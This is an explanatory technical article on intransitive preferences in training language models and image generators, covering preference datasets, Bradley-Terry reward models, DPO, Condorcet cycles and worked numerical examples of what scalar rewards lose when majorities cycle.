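# Intransitive human preferences and relative-reward regression in training language models and image generators

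## Pairwise comparisons, reward models and policies

Developers train language models and image generators partly on human choices. A person sees two answers to the same question, or two pictures for the same description, and picks the better one. These preferences are intransitive when they form a cycle, as when most people pick answer a over b and b over c, but c over a. The usual training methods turn the choices into a score for each answer, and no set of scores can rank a above b, b above c, and c above a. Relative-reward regression, another training method, works with the difference in score between two answers, and its inventors say it extends to intransitive preferences.

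Human comparisons matter most for tasks without a checkable answer. A program can check the solution to an equation, but it cannot easily judge a story's creativity, pace or plot. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the story as an example of why human feedback is still needed. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) adds that asking people to compare answers is practical because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

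### How researchers collect comparisons

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA built one of the largest open collections of human choices between texts. They took prompts from records of real conversations with chatbots and had two language models from a pool of 17 answer each one. Three to five people then judged each pair of answers independently. They used a six-grade scale, from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, with no option for a tie, and wrote a sentence or two to justify each judgment. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, producing 40,476 judged pairs. Most of this detail tends to be lost before training. Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce a graded judgment to a binary label, which marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected.

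For images, Kirstain and colleagues collected *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) through a web application in which users type a prompt, see two generated images and choose the one they prefer or declare a tie. The first release had over 500,000 examples. The second version has 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts, according to *FestDPO* (2026). The data include anonymous user identifiers, which *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses to fit personalised rewards for the 631 users with the most recorded choices.

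In Pick-a-Pic, the application's users judge the images. For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) recruited annotators, who qualified by correctly judging at least 16 of 20 pairs from a set labelled by professional artists. Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each pair. Their average agreement was 76.5%, compared with 59.9% in the dataset's predecessor. Another part of the dataset consists of choices that users of the image generator Midjourney had already made among four images on Discord. The full dataset contains 1.17 million comparisons.

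Both teams discarded pairs on which the annotators disagreed too much. Wang and colleagues kept the three closest judgments for each pair and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points, reasoning that the task was then too subjective or that the judges had missed something. Ma and colleagues used annotated pairs for training only if the confidence across annotators exceeded 95%. This filtering is sensible if disagreement comes from carelessness, but if it comes from real differences in taste, the filter removes the pairs with close votes, and one such pair can be enough to complete a cycle of preferences.

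### Preference as a probability

People also contradict their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a single choice may not reflect a stable preference.

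Theorists therefore work with a preference probability, P(y ≻ y' | x), which is the chance that a randomly drawn judge prefers output y to output y' for prompt x. Each recorded choice is then like one toss of a coin with that bias. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines the probability as an average over people, so all the randomness comes from which person is asked. The repeated judgments suggest that some of the randomness lies within the person, but the definition still works if the same person on another day counts as another judge. Many teams now use another language model as the judge because its choices cost much less than people's.

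*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) adds the condition that the probabilities of preferring each output in a pair sum to one: P(y ≻ y' | x) = 1 − P(y' ≻ y | x). If 80% of judges prefer a to b, the other 20% prefer b to a. One output beats another when the probability that it is preferred is above one half.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) defines transitivity in the standard way, as the condition that if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c. It pairs this with completeness, which requires that any two outputs can be compared. If preferences over a finite list of outputs satisfy both conditions and contain no ties, one can rank the outputs from best to worst and assign them numbers so that the output with the higher number wins each comparison. Majority preferences are intransitive when a beats b,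 b beats c and c beats a. A group can produce such a cycle even when every member has a consistent ranking.

### From choices to scores

A reward model is a learned function r(x, y) that gives each output y a single numerical score for a prompt x. Developers usually build one from a language model by adding a small final layer that outputs the score. Ma and colleagues built one for images in much the same way, starting from a model that takes both the image and the prompt as input.

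The difficulty is that nobody has recorded any scores. The data contain only choices, so training needs an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. Nearly all reward models take it from the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strength is the exponential of the score, the formula becomes:

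P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 1.39 gives 80%. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding ten points to every output's score doesn't change them.

Zeng and colleagues show how the Bradley-Terry formula can arise from random errors in judgment. Suppose that a judge perceives each output's score with an error, drawn independently each time from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the output that looks better. The judge's choices then follow the formula exactly. On this reading, everybody shares one ranking, and all disagreement comes from random error. A population split between people who like short answers and people who like thorough ones does not fit that description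 very well, although the formula may still approximate its choices.

To fit the reward model, developers adjust its parameters until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For a prompt x with chosen output y₁ and rejected output y₂, the quantity to minimise is:

−ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

If the model already scores the chosen output two points higher, this loss is about 0.13. If it scores the chosen output two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the parameters strongly toward reversing that order. Ma and colleagues use a variant that gives each image a bell curve of possible scores instead of a single score, so the model can represent uncertainty about hard cases. The predicted winner is still the image with the higher average score, so this variant also ranks the images from best to worst.

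Azar and colleagues identify two approximations in this approach. It replaces preferences between pairs with a separate score for each output, and it assumes those scores stay accurate for outputs unlike any in the training data. Munos and colleagues avoid the first with a preference model, a learned function that takes two outputs and returns the probability that one is preferred to the other, without scoring either one separately.

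### Training the policy

The policy is the model that the developers want to improve. It gives a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt, and π(y | x) is the probability that it produces output y for prompt x. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so π(y | x) is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. Many image generators also work in steps. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) treats the whole sequence of steps as a single output, so the same notation covers text and images.

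The usual pipeline is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers begin with a reference policy, π₀, which is a model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers. They collect comparisons between outputs and fit a reward model to these comparisons. The policy then generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and developers update the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern, Lambert gives about 10,000 examples for the imitation stage, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last stage. Leading developers now go through many rounds and add other kinds of training, such as rewards for correct answers in mathematics, but they still train on preferences.

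The last stage does not maximise the reward alone. A reward model is only reliable near the outputs it has learned from, and a policy that strays far enough will find outputs with high scores that people dislike. So the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a given prompt it is:

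KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) · ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

The sum runs over all possible outputs y. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. It becomes large when the new policy often produces outputs that the old one almost never produced.

A case with only two outputs illustrates the trade-off between reward and divergence from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy produces each output half the time, and the first scores one point higher than the second. Moving to a 90/10 split raises the average reward by 0.4 and gives a divergence of 0.37. With β = 1, the gain barely exceeds the penalty, and the best split is about 73/27. With β = 0.25, the best policy produces the first output about 98% of the time. A weak penalty can therefore turn a modest difference in score into near-certainty about which output the policy produces, so it is important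 that the scores are meaningful.

Most comparisons in this field involve two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples outputs from the current policy, then raises the probability of those that score better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. It stops adjusting an output's probability once that probability has moved a set proportion from its value at the time of sampling. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on recorded pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference policy.

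DPO still relies on scores, because its loss comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, with the policy's own probabilities standing in for the reward. Azar and colleagues stress that it depends heavily on replacing pairwise preferences with individual scores.

### Three answers in a cycle

Consider one prompt and three answers, a, b and c. The figures are invented, but nothing about them is extreme.

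| Comparison | Preference probability | Win margin |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | P(a ≻ b) = 0.80 | 0.6 |
| b against c | P(b ≻ c) = 0.60 | 0.2 |
| c against a | P(c ≻ a) = 0.55 | 0.1 |

The win margin of one output over another is l(y, y') = 2P(y ≻ y') − 1, the share of judges who prefer y minus the share who prefer y'. It runs from −1 to 1 and changes sign when the outputs are swapped. Among the three answers a, b and c, a beats b by a wide margin but loses narrowly to c, with a margin of −0.1, and no answer beats both of the others.

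A reward model that gives each answer a single score cannot agree with all three majorities, because it would have to score a above b, b above c and c above a. Fitting still produces three scores, and optimisation produces a policy that favours the highest-scoring answer. The procedure does not alert the developer that a majority would have preferred one of the other answers.

Gao and colleagues train the policy by regression on relative rewards, the differences r(x, y) − r(x, y'), and write that their method can "be extended to handle the intransitive preferences we frequently see in practice". When the comparisons contain a cycle, what objective should developers train a model towards, and does regression on relative rewards achieve it?

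## How pairwise preferences become intransitive

A training objective needs to allow for cycles only if they come from real differences in taste, because those cycles remain however much data a developer collects. Cycles caused by careless clicking disappear once enough people have judged each pair.

### Consistent people with different rankings

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 that a group's majorities can cycle although every member has a consistent ranking. The percentages for the three answers a, b and c arise in this way if the judges fall into four groups:

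| Share of judges | Ranking, best first | Prefers a to b | Prefers b to c | Prefers c to a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | a, b, c | yes | yes | no |
| 20% | b, c, a | no | yes | yes |
| 35% | c, a, b | yes | no | yes |
| 5% | a, c, b | yes | no | no |
| Total in favour | | 80% | 60% | 55% |

Each judge's own ranking is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle because a different majority wins each comparison. For instance, the 40% who rank a first are in the majorities that prefer a to b and b to c, but the other two large groups outvote them by preferring c to a.

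In such a cycle, a person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities, because agreeing with all three would make their own preferences cyclic. The three percentages therefore add up to at most 200% (195% in the example), so at least one majority is no larger than two thirds. If people with consistent rankings agree by 80% or more on every pair, their majorities cannot form a cycle of three.

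Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that any set of answers with a longer cycle also contains a cycle of three, as long as no pair is tied. They also randomly varied the shares of people holding each of the six possible rankings of three answers, and about 6% of the combinations produced a cycle. Because these combinations were arbitrary, cycles might be much less common in a real population, where most people recognise a bad answer, or more common, because opinion splits into a few camps. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard, who found a cycle in Danish voters' preferences among possible prime ministers.

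### One person comparing on different features

A single person can also have cyclic preferences. In *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954), the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. Partner x was very intelligent, plain-looking and well off; y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor; and z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Each partner beats one rival on two of the three features, so a student who picks whichever partner is better on more features will prefer x to y, y to z and z to x.

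The students' majority preferences formed a cycle. They preferred x to y by 39 votes to 23, y to z by 57 to 5, and z to x by 33 to 29. Seventeen students had the same cycle in their own choices. Some students must have been inconsistent, because the three majorities contain 129 votes and 62 consistent people could have supplied at most two each, or 124. Without the 17 students, the group would have had no cycle, since y would have beaten x by 23 to 22 and z by 40 to 5. The group's cycle therefore depended on cycles in its members' own choices, although May's experiment is often cited as an example of cycles that come from aggregation.

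The psychologist Amos Tversky tried to produce cycles in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents. Participants saw the chance of winning as the shaded part of a disc, which made neighbouring gambles look almost equally likely to pay out. Tversky expected people to ignore this small difference and choose the larger prize when they compared neighbours. When they compared the first gamble with the last, he expected them to notice the difference in probability and choose the likelier win.

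Tversky first tested 18 students and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. They chose between each pair of gambles 20 times over several weeks, and most of them cycled as he had predicted. Because he selected them this way, the experiment is little help in estimating how many people would cycle, but it shows that some do so repeatedly when small differences are easy to overlook and large ones are not. Answers from language models also differ in ways that are easy to overlook when small but not when large. A judge might ignore a small loss of accuracy between two answers when one is much better written, but object once several such losses have added up.

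### Wavering and random error

A person with consistent preferences will also produce some cycles by mistake. In the small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who judged the same pairs twice repeated 68% of their choices. Someone who picks the answer they like better 80% of the time, independently each time, would repeat the same share. Suppose this person's true ranking is a, b, c and they judge each pair once. Their choices form a cycle with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. These accidental cycles disappear if the person judges each pair many times and only the majority choice for each pair is counted.

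Tversky's participants judged each pair many times, so simple errors like these don't explain his result well. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober raised a subtler objection in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). A person may have a consistent ranking at every moment but a different one on different days. Their choices over several weeks are then a mixture of rankings, which can cycle for the same reason that Condorcet gave for a group's votes. They argued that researchers should therefore test whether choices exceed the 200% limit, since no mixture of consistent rankings can. They repeated Tversky's experiment with modern prizes and added two other sets of gambles. Mixtures of consistent rankings fitted nearly all the choices of their 18 participants.

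In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (2022), Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Michele Garagnani used decision times to help separate real preferences from slips, because people usually choose faster when they strongly prefer one option. In two datasets, they attributed 19% and 14% of the cycles their method could classify to truly intransitive preferences. This suggests that most cycles in one person's choices are noise.

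This dispute matters more for psychology than for training. A developer wants to know whether the preference probabilities cycle, and those probabilities treat one person's judgments on different days like judgments from different people. P(y ≻ y' | x) can therefore contain a cycle even if people only waver between several consistent rankings. More data will remove a cycle only if it comes from random error around a single ranking.

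### Language models as judges

Language models that judge answers in place of people produce cycles too. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which one language model compares the answers of others. For each instruction, they took answers from three models and asked the judge to compare all three pairs. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results to reduce position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second.

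With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences were intransitive for 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, depending on which three models had written the answers. The rate was highest when all three were about equally good. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the rate was 20.9% to 22.9%. These rates include some patterns with ties, so the share of strict cycles is somewhat lower. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo was close to this rate, and Xu and colleagues suggest that it often could not tell which answer was better and relied on its biases instead.

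The cycles largely cancelled out across instructions. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over the whole benchmark, they found no cycle among 20 models. This is reassuring for people who rank models on leaderboards, but less so for developers who train them, because training compares answers to the same prompt and the cycles occurred on individual prompts.

Both judges are old, and newer models seem to be more consistent. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose which of two questions to answer and then answer it. More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices, with a correlation of −0.67. Some of this correlation comes from position bias, which is strongest in weak models. When the researchers excluded six models with a strong bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60. In a similar experiment with work tasks, excluding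 the biased models left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be chance. The models chose tasks for themselves rather than judging answers, so the study is only indirect evidence about judges.

### Cycles as a mixture of orderings

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (September 2026), Chawla, Thompson and Young apply Condorcet's explanation to a single language model. They propose that a model's choices come from several internally consistent rankings, and that the model uses one of them each time it answers. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should kill, which of two cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each model saw every pair in both orders and with four versions of the prompt.

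They first tested whether a single ranking with random errors could explain the choices. Their test used strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c by at least the larger of those two majorities. For example, if a beats b 80% of the time and b beats c 60% of the time, a should beat c at least 80% of the time. For each model, they measured the average shortfall from this condition and compared it with the shortfall in simulated choices based on one ranking. The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly all cases, including when they looked at one prompt and one order of presentation at a time.

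They then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry rankings, each with an added share of random choices. They also fitted the mixture to human votes on whom the car should kill, taken from an online experiment called the Moral Machine. The ranking with the largest weight in the human votes, 59%, favored sparing children and pregnant women. A second, with 26%, favored law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, over children and pregnant women. A third had the remaining 15%. Google's Gemma 4 31B had only one ranking, which resembled the human ranking with the largest weight.

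On factual questions, the rankings seemed to reflect persistent confusion more than different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver 41st by population among the 50 cities in its main ranking, but third in two smaller rankings. Of the sets of three cities that included Denver, 13.8% violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7% of all sets.

This is good evidence that one noisy ranking is often too simple, but weaker evidence of cycles. Strong stochastic transitivity requires more than the absence of cycles. If a beats b 80% of the time, b beats c 60% of the time and a beats c 60% of the time, the condition fails even though the ranking a, b, c matches the majority preference for every pair. Gemma 3 12B failed the test on all four tasks, but a single ranking was enough to describe its choices on three of them. The mixture predicted choices on unseen pairs better than one ranking,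 but the advantage was small or absent for jokes and cities.

The test also assumes that the random errors follow the same distribution for every item. If they don't, errors alone can produce a cycle. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) gives the example of Efron's dice, four dice with unusual numbers on their faces. Each die beats the next two thirds of the time, and the last beats the first just as often. A judge could produce the same kind of cycle if their impressions of some answers vary much more than their impressions of others. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a mixture of rankings from errors that are correlated across items.

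### How often cycles occur in preference data

Papers on training methods, including the one by Gao and colleagues, tend to treat cycles in human preferences as an established fact. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) say that human preferences are often cyclic, but they support this by citing Tversky and work on voting, and they use synthetic data for their own tests of cyclic preferences. Tversky's results came from eight selected students, and neither they nor the work on voting show how often people's choices between chatbot answers form a cycle.

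A theorem by Liu and colleagues seems to settle the matter without any data. They assume that each of m judges, with m at least 3, has a strict ranking of n answers. The judges draw their rankings independently from the Luce model, which gives every answer a positive weight. A judge picks the top answer with a probability proportional to its weight, then picks the second from those that are left, and so on. If all weights lie between two fixed positive bounds, the probability that the judges' majorities contain at least one cycle satisfies:

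P(cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂ · n)

The positive constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the number of judges and the bounds on the weights, but not on n. As the number of answers grows, a cycle becomes almost certain.

If three judges rank the answers to a prompt and all rankings are equally likely, any set of three answers has a 1/18 (5.6%) chance of forming a cycle. Ten answers contain 120 sets of three, which would form six or seven cycles on average. A language model can give an enormous number of answers to a prompt, and Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models have a high probability of failing to represent human preferences.

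This conclusion depends on treating the m judges as the entire population. In the Luce model, the probability that a randomly drawn judge ranks one answer above another follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with the weights as strengths. The population the judges come from therefore has no cycles, and a reward model could represent it perfectly. Cycles arise because a panel of three or five people will get some majorities wrong by chance, and cycles become rarer as the panel grows. The theorem is a problem for reward models if developers want to satisfy these particular judges. Usually, though, the judges are a sample of future users, and then the theorem mostly shows that small panels are unreliable.

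It also guarantees only that at least one cycle exists among the n answers. A cycle among three poor answers hardly matters for training if another answer beats all three.

The highest measured rate comes from Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and trained a separate reward model for each attribute. They then generated 20 answers to each prompt and had the five models vote on each pair of answers. For 57% of the prompts, the majority preferences contained at least one cycle.

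This figure shows that judging answers on several attributes can easily lead to cycles, as in May's experiment. It doesn't measure how often human choices form cycles, because real judges don't give the five attributes one vote each and the reward models were often wrong, with accuracies between 59% and 78% on unseen ratings. A prompt could also easily have at least one cycle, because 20 answers contain 1,140 sets of three. A third of all prompts had between one and nine cycles.

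The closest thing to direct evidence from human choices between texts comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, tests these votes against a prediction of the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, the log odds of each comparison, ln(P / (1 − P)), is a difference between two scores, so the log odds around any loop from a to b to c and back to a must sum to zero. In the worked example, the sum is 1.39 + 0.41 + 0.20, or about 2. Xing finds that the sums for the Chatbot Arena votes differ from zero by more than sampling error can explain.

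This shows that no set of scores reproduces the votes exactly, but it does not show that the majorities cycle. For example, the percentages 80%, 60% and 60% have a sum of 1.39, yet they gave a consistent ranking above. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) likewise distinguishes a cyclic component in the data from the intransitivity it may or may not cause. The votes also compare whole models, pooled over many prompts, whereas training needs preferences between answers to one prompt.

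Xing attributes the deviation to limited attention. Some differences between answers are easy to see and others take effort to find, so the same difference in quality can produce a large majority on one pair and a narrow one on another. Limited attention alone would never turn a majority against the better answer, so it could not create a majority cycle. A cycle would also require a bias that varies from pair to pair, such as a habit of picking the first answer when the order of presentation is uneven.

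No published study appears to have counted majority cycles among texts or images that people compared for the same prompt. One reason is that many datasets could not contain any. The annotators of HelpSteer3-Preference saw only two answers per prompt, and a cycle needs three. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) derives its comparisons from numerical ratings, so one person's preferences within a conversation cannot form a cycle. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) has training data in which a single annotator ranked each of 107,515 groups of four images, so no group can contain a cycle either. Its test data would be more useful for counting majority cycles, because ten annotators judged each of 400 groups of nine or ten images.

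Even with ten annotators per comparison, many majorities would be in doubt. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined 5,016 comparisons from Pick-a-Pic, each between two image generators on the same prompt and with at least ten decisive votes. In 14.2% of them, the estimated margin of preference was 0.10 or less. Chance can easily reverse a majority this narrow, which may create a cycle or hide one. In the worked example, c beats a by 55% to 45%, and it would take almost 400 votes to distinguish this reliably from an even split. Preference datasets rarely have more than a few votes per pair, so they can't be used to count cycles reliably.

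### What disagreement between annotators implies

In an appendix, Gao and colleagues argue more indirectly that cycles become much more probable as the number of possible outputs grows, and they see this "reflected in the high levels of annotator disagreement" in datasets for language models. But people can disagree a great deal without any cycle. If three answers have scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the best answer beats the second 55% of the time and the worst 60% of the time, and the second beats the worst 55% of the time. At least 40% of judges disagree with the majority on every pair, yet a reward model with these three scores predicts all the probabilities correctly.

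Disagreement isn't necessary for a cycle either. If everyone made the same circular choices as Tversky's participants, they would agree on every pair and the majority preferences would still form a cycle. If each person instead ranks the options consistently, a cycle among three options requires at least a third of people to disagree with the majority on at least one pair. High disagreement therefore allows cycles, but researchers need votes on all three pairs to find one.

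## What a scalar reward loses when preferences cycle

The proof that no reward function can agree with all three majorities among the answers a, b and c takes two lines:

If r(a) > r(b) and r(b) > r(c), then r(a) > r(c).

But c beats a, so the function would also need r(c) > r(a), which is a contradiction.

The proof doesn't use the Bradley-Terry formula, so it covers every method that predicts the output with the higher score will win. More data or a larger reward model cannot help. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, cycles are the only obstacle to representing preferences with a scalar reward. Without a cycle, one can score each output by how many others it beats. In the worked example, each answer beats one other, so all three get the same score.

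### Fitting scores to a cycle

Suppose a developer collects the same large number of votes on each of the three pairs. The Bradley-Terry scores that make these votes most probable are about 0.34 for a, −0.27 for b and −0.07 for c.

Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that, under the fitted scores, each answer's predicted win probabilities must have the same sum as its true ones. Answer a wins 80% of the time against b and 45% against c, for a total of 125%. The fitted scores predict 65% and 60%, which have the same total, but both probabilities are wrong.

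The fit also depends on which pairs the developer compared. This table gives the predictions when votes cover all three pairs equally and when one pair is missing:

| Comparison | Truth | All pairs | No votes on a and c | No votes on a and b | No votes on b and c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(a ≻ b) | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| P(b ≻ c) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| P(c ≻ a) | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
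| Highest score | | a | a | b | c |

With all pairs included, every prediction is too low by about 0.15. The errors are equal because the totals are right: if the model underestimates a against b, it must overestimate a against c by the same amount, and so on around the cycle. The resulting ranking is a, c, b, which agrees with only one of the three majorities. The ranking a, b, c would agree with two, but Bradley-Terry fitting doesn't maximize the number of majorities matched, and b's heavy loss to a pulls its score below c's.

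Policy optimisation then amplifies the result. For a reward r, the policy that best balances reward against the divergence penalty is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). If the reference policy produces the three answers equally often and β is 0.1, the trained policy produces answer a 98% of the time, although 55% of judges prefer answer c to answer a.

When votes on one pair are missing, the model reproduces the other two probabilities exactly and extrapolates to the third. Without votes on a and c, it multiplies the odds of a over b (4 to 1) by the odds of b over c (3 to 2) to get 6 to 1. It therefore predicts that a beats c 86% of the time, when the true figure is 45%. Pásztor and colleagues point out that any of the three answers can become the favourite, depending on which pair is missing.

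A developer would have trouble noticing this error because the model predicts the recorded comparisons perfectly, and testing it on new votes for the same two pairs would not reveal the problem. In a dataset with only two answers per prompt, such as HelpSteer3-Preference, the reward model's scores for other answers depend on what it has learned from similar comparisons on other prompts.

### The ranking part and the cyclic part

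It is possible to work out exactly how much of a set of preferences a score can capture. The method is to look for a score f whose differences come as close as possible to the win margins l(y, y'). If y and y' are independent draws from a distribution q over outputs, the quantity to minimise is:

average of [l(y, y') − (f(y) − f(y'))]²

Each output appears in some pairs as y and in others as y'. Both kinds of pair contribute equally to the derivative with respect to its score, because the margin changes sign when the outputs are swapped. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

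f(y) = Σ q(y') · l(y, y') + constant

The best score f(y) for an output y is therefore its average win margin against outputs y' drawn from q, plus an arbitrary constant. The constant does not affect the ranking, and setting it to zero makes the scores average zero over q. Subtracting f(y) − f(y') from each margin leaves a remainder that, for every y, averages zero over y' drawn from q. No output has an overall advantage in this remainder, so it is purely cyclic.

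For a uniform q, which includes the chance of comparing an answer with itself, the scores are:

f(a) = (0 + 0.6 − 0.1) / 3 = 1/6

f(b) = (−0.6 + 0 + 0.2) / 3 = −2/15

f(c) = (0.1 − 0.2 + 0) / 3 = −1/30

| Comparison | Win margin | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| b against c | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| c against a | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

Score differences around a loop sum to zero, so the cyclic part accounts for the entire sum of the margins, 0.9. In this example, the ranking part makes up about a third of the sum of squared margins (0.14 out of 0.41).

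The score still correctly measures how well an answer does on average against outputs drawn from q, which may be all a developer needs to improve on one fixed model. But it doesn't show whether that answer would beat a particular alternative.

The average also depends on q. Suppose 20% of outputs are a, 20% are b and 60% are c. The scores become 0.06, 0 and −0.02, so b overtakes c, because b beats c and c is now the most common opponent. If c makes up 80% of outputs and the other two 10% each, b also overtakes a. The preferences are the same in all these cases. If the margins had no cyclic part, changing q would add the same constant to every score and leave the ranking unchanged. When q is the policy in training, f is the self-play reward, which changes as the policy changes.

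Bradley-Terry scores depend on q in the same way. If both outputs in each comparison are independent draws from q, the fitted scores satisfy:

Σ q(y') · σ(r(y) − r(y')) = Σ q(y') · P(y ≻ y')

The left side depends on y only through r(y), and it increases with r(y). Outputs with a higher average win probability against q therefore get higher Bradley-Terry scores, and b and c swap places in this fit too. The two rankings can differ if the developer chooses pairs another way, for example by never comparing a with c.

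Huang and colleagues split preferences in the same way but start from the log odds instead of the win margin. They use a result from game theory that the split is unique once the distribution of outputs is fixed. With a uniform distribution, the split gives the worked example a cyclic part of 0.66 on every pair and scores of 0.40 for a, −0.33 for b and −0.07 for c, so the ranking is again a, c, b.

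### Four kinds of preferences

A reward model can favour the wrong answer without any cycle, and it can favour the right one despite a cycle. Liu and colleagues distinguish four cases. These depend on whether there is a Condorcet winner, an output that beats every other output in more than half of comparisons:

| Preferences | Condorcet winner | Answer with the highest fitted score |
|---|---|---|
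| No cycle, Bradley-Terry formula holds | Yes | The Condorcet winner |
| No cycle, Bradley-Terry formula fails | Yes | Possibly another answer |
| Cycle among some of the answers | Yes | Possibly another answer |
| Cycle | No | An answer that loses to some other answer |

Preferences can fail to fit the Bradley-Terry formula even without a cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example with five judges and three answers, here called u, v and w. Two judges rank them u, v, w and three rank them w, u, v. Answer w is the Condorcet winner because it beats each rival by three votes to two. But u beats v by five votes to none, so u gets the most votes across all the pairs. A Bradley-Terry fit on equal numbers of comparisons for each pair puts u first and predicts that it beats w 58% of the time, although only 40% of the judges prefer it to w. A developer may therefore have good reason to drop the formula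 even if people's preferences never cycle.

Their example of a cycle with a Condorcet winner has four answers. Three of them form a cycle with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%, and the fourth beats each of them, with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote. No reward function agrees with all six majorities. But Bradley-Terry scores fitted to equal numbers of votes on each pair still put the fourth answer first, because it has the highest average win rate, so the cycle does little harm in this case.

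The worked example belongs to the last case. Preferences must contain a cycle whenever there is no Condorcet winner and no pair is tied. Every answer then loses to another, so with a finite number of answers, moving repeatedly from an answer to one that beats it eventually leads back to an answer already visited. Reward-based training still settles on one favourite in this case, whereas an objective based directly on pairwise preferences leads to a mixture of answers, called the minimax winner.

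### Why direct preference optimisation has the same problem

For a chosen output y₁ and a rejected output y₂, DPO minimises:

−ln σ(β · ln(π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)) − β · ln(π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)))

DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss with β · ln(π / π₀) in place of the reward. This term is also a single number for each output, so it cannot reproduce a cycle either. With enough data and a flexible enough policy, DPO reaches the same policy as optimising the fitted reward. Given equal votes on all three pairs and β = 0.1, that policy also produces answer a 98% of the time.

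Azar and colleagues describe both approaches as special cases of one objective. The policy's outputs y compete with outputs y' from a fixed distribution μ, and training maximises:

average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y' | x)) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here Ψ is any non-decreasing function of the preference probability. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and Ψ is the log odds, the optimal policy is the same as for DPO and reward-based training.

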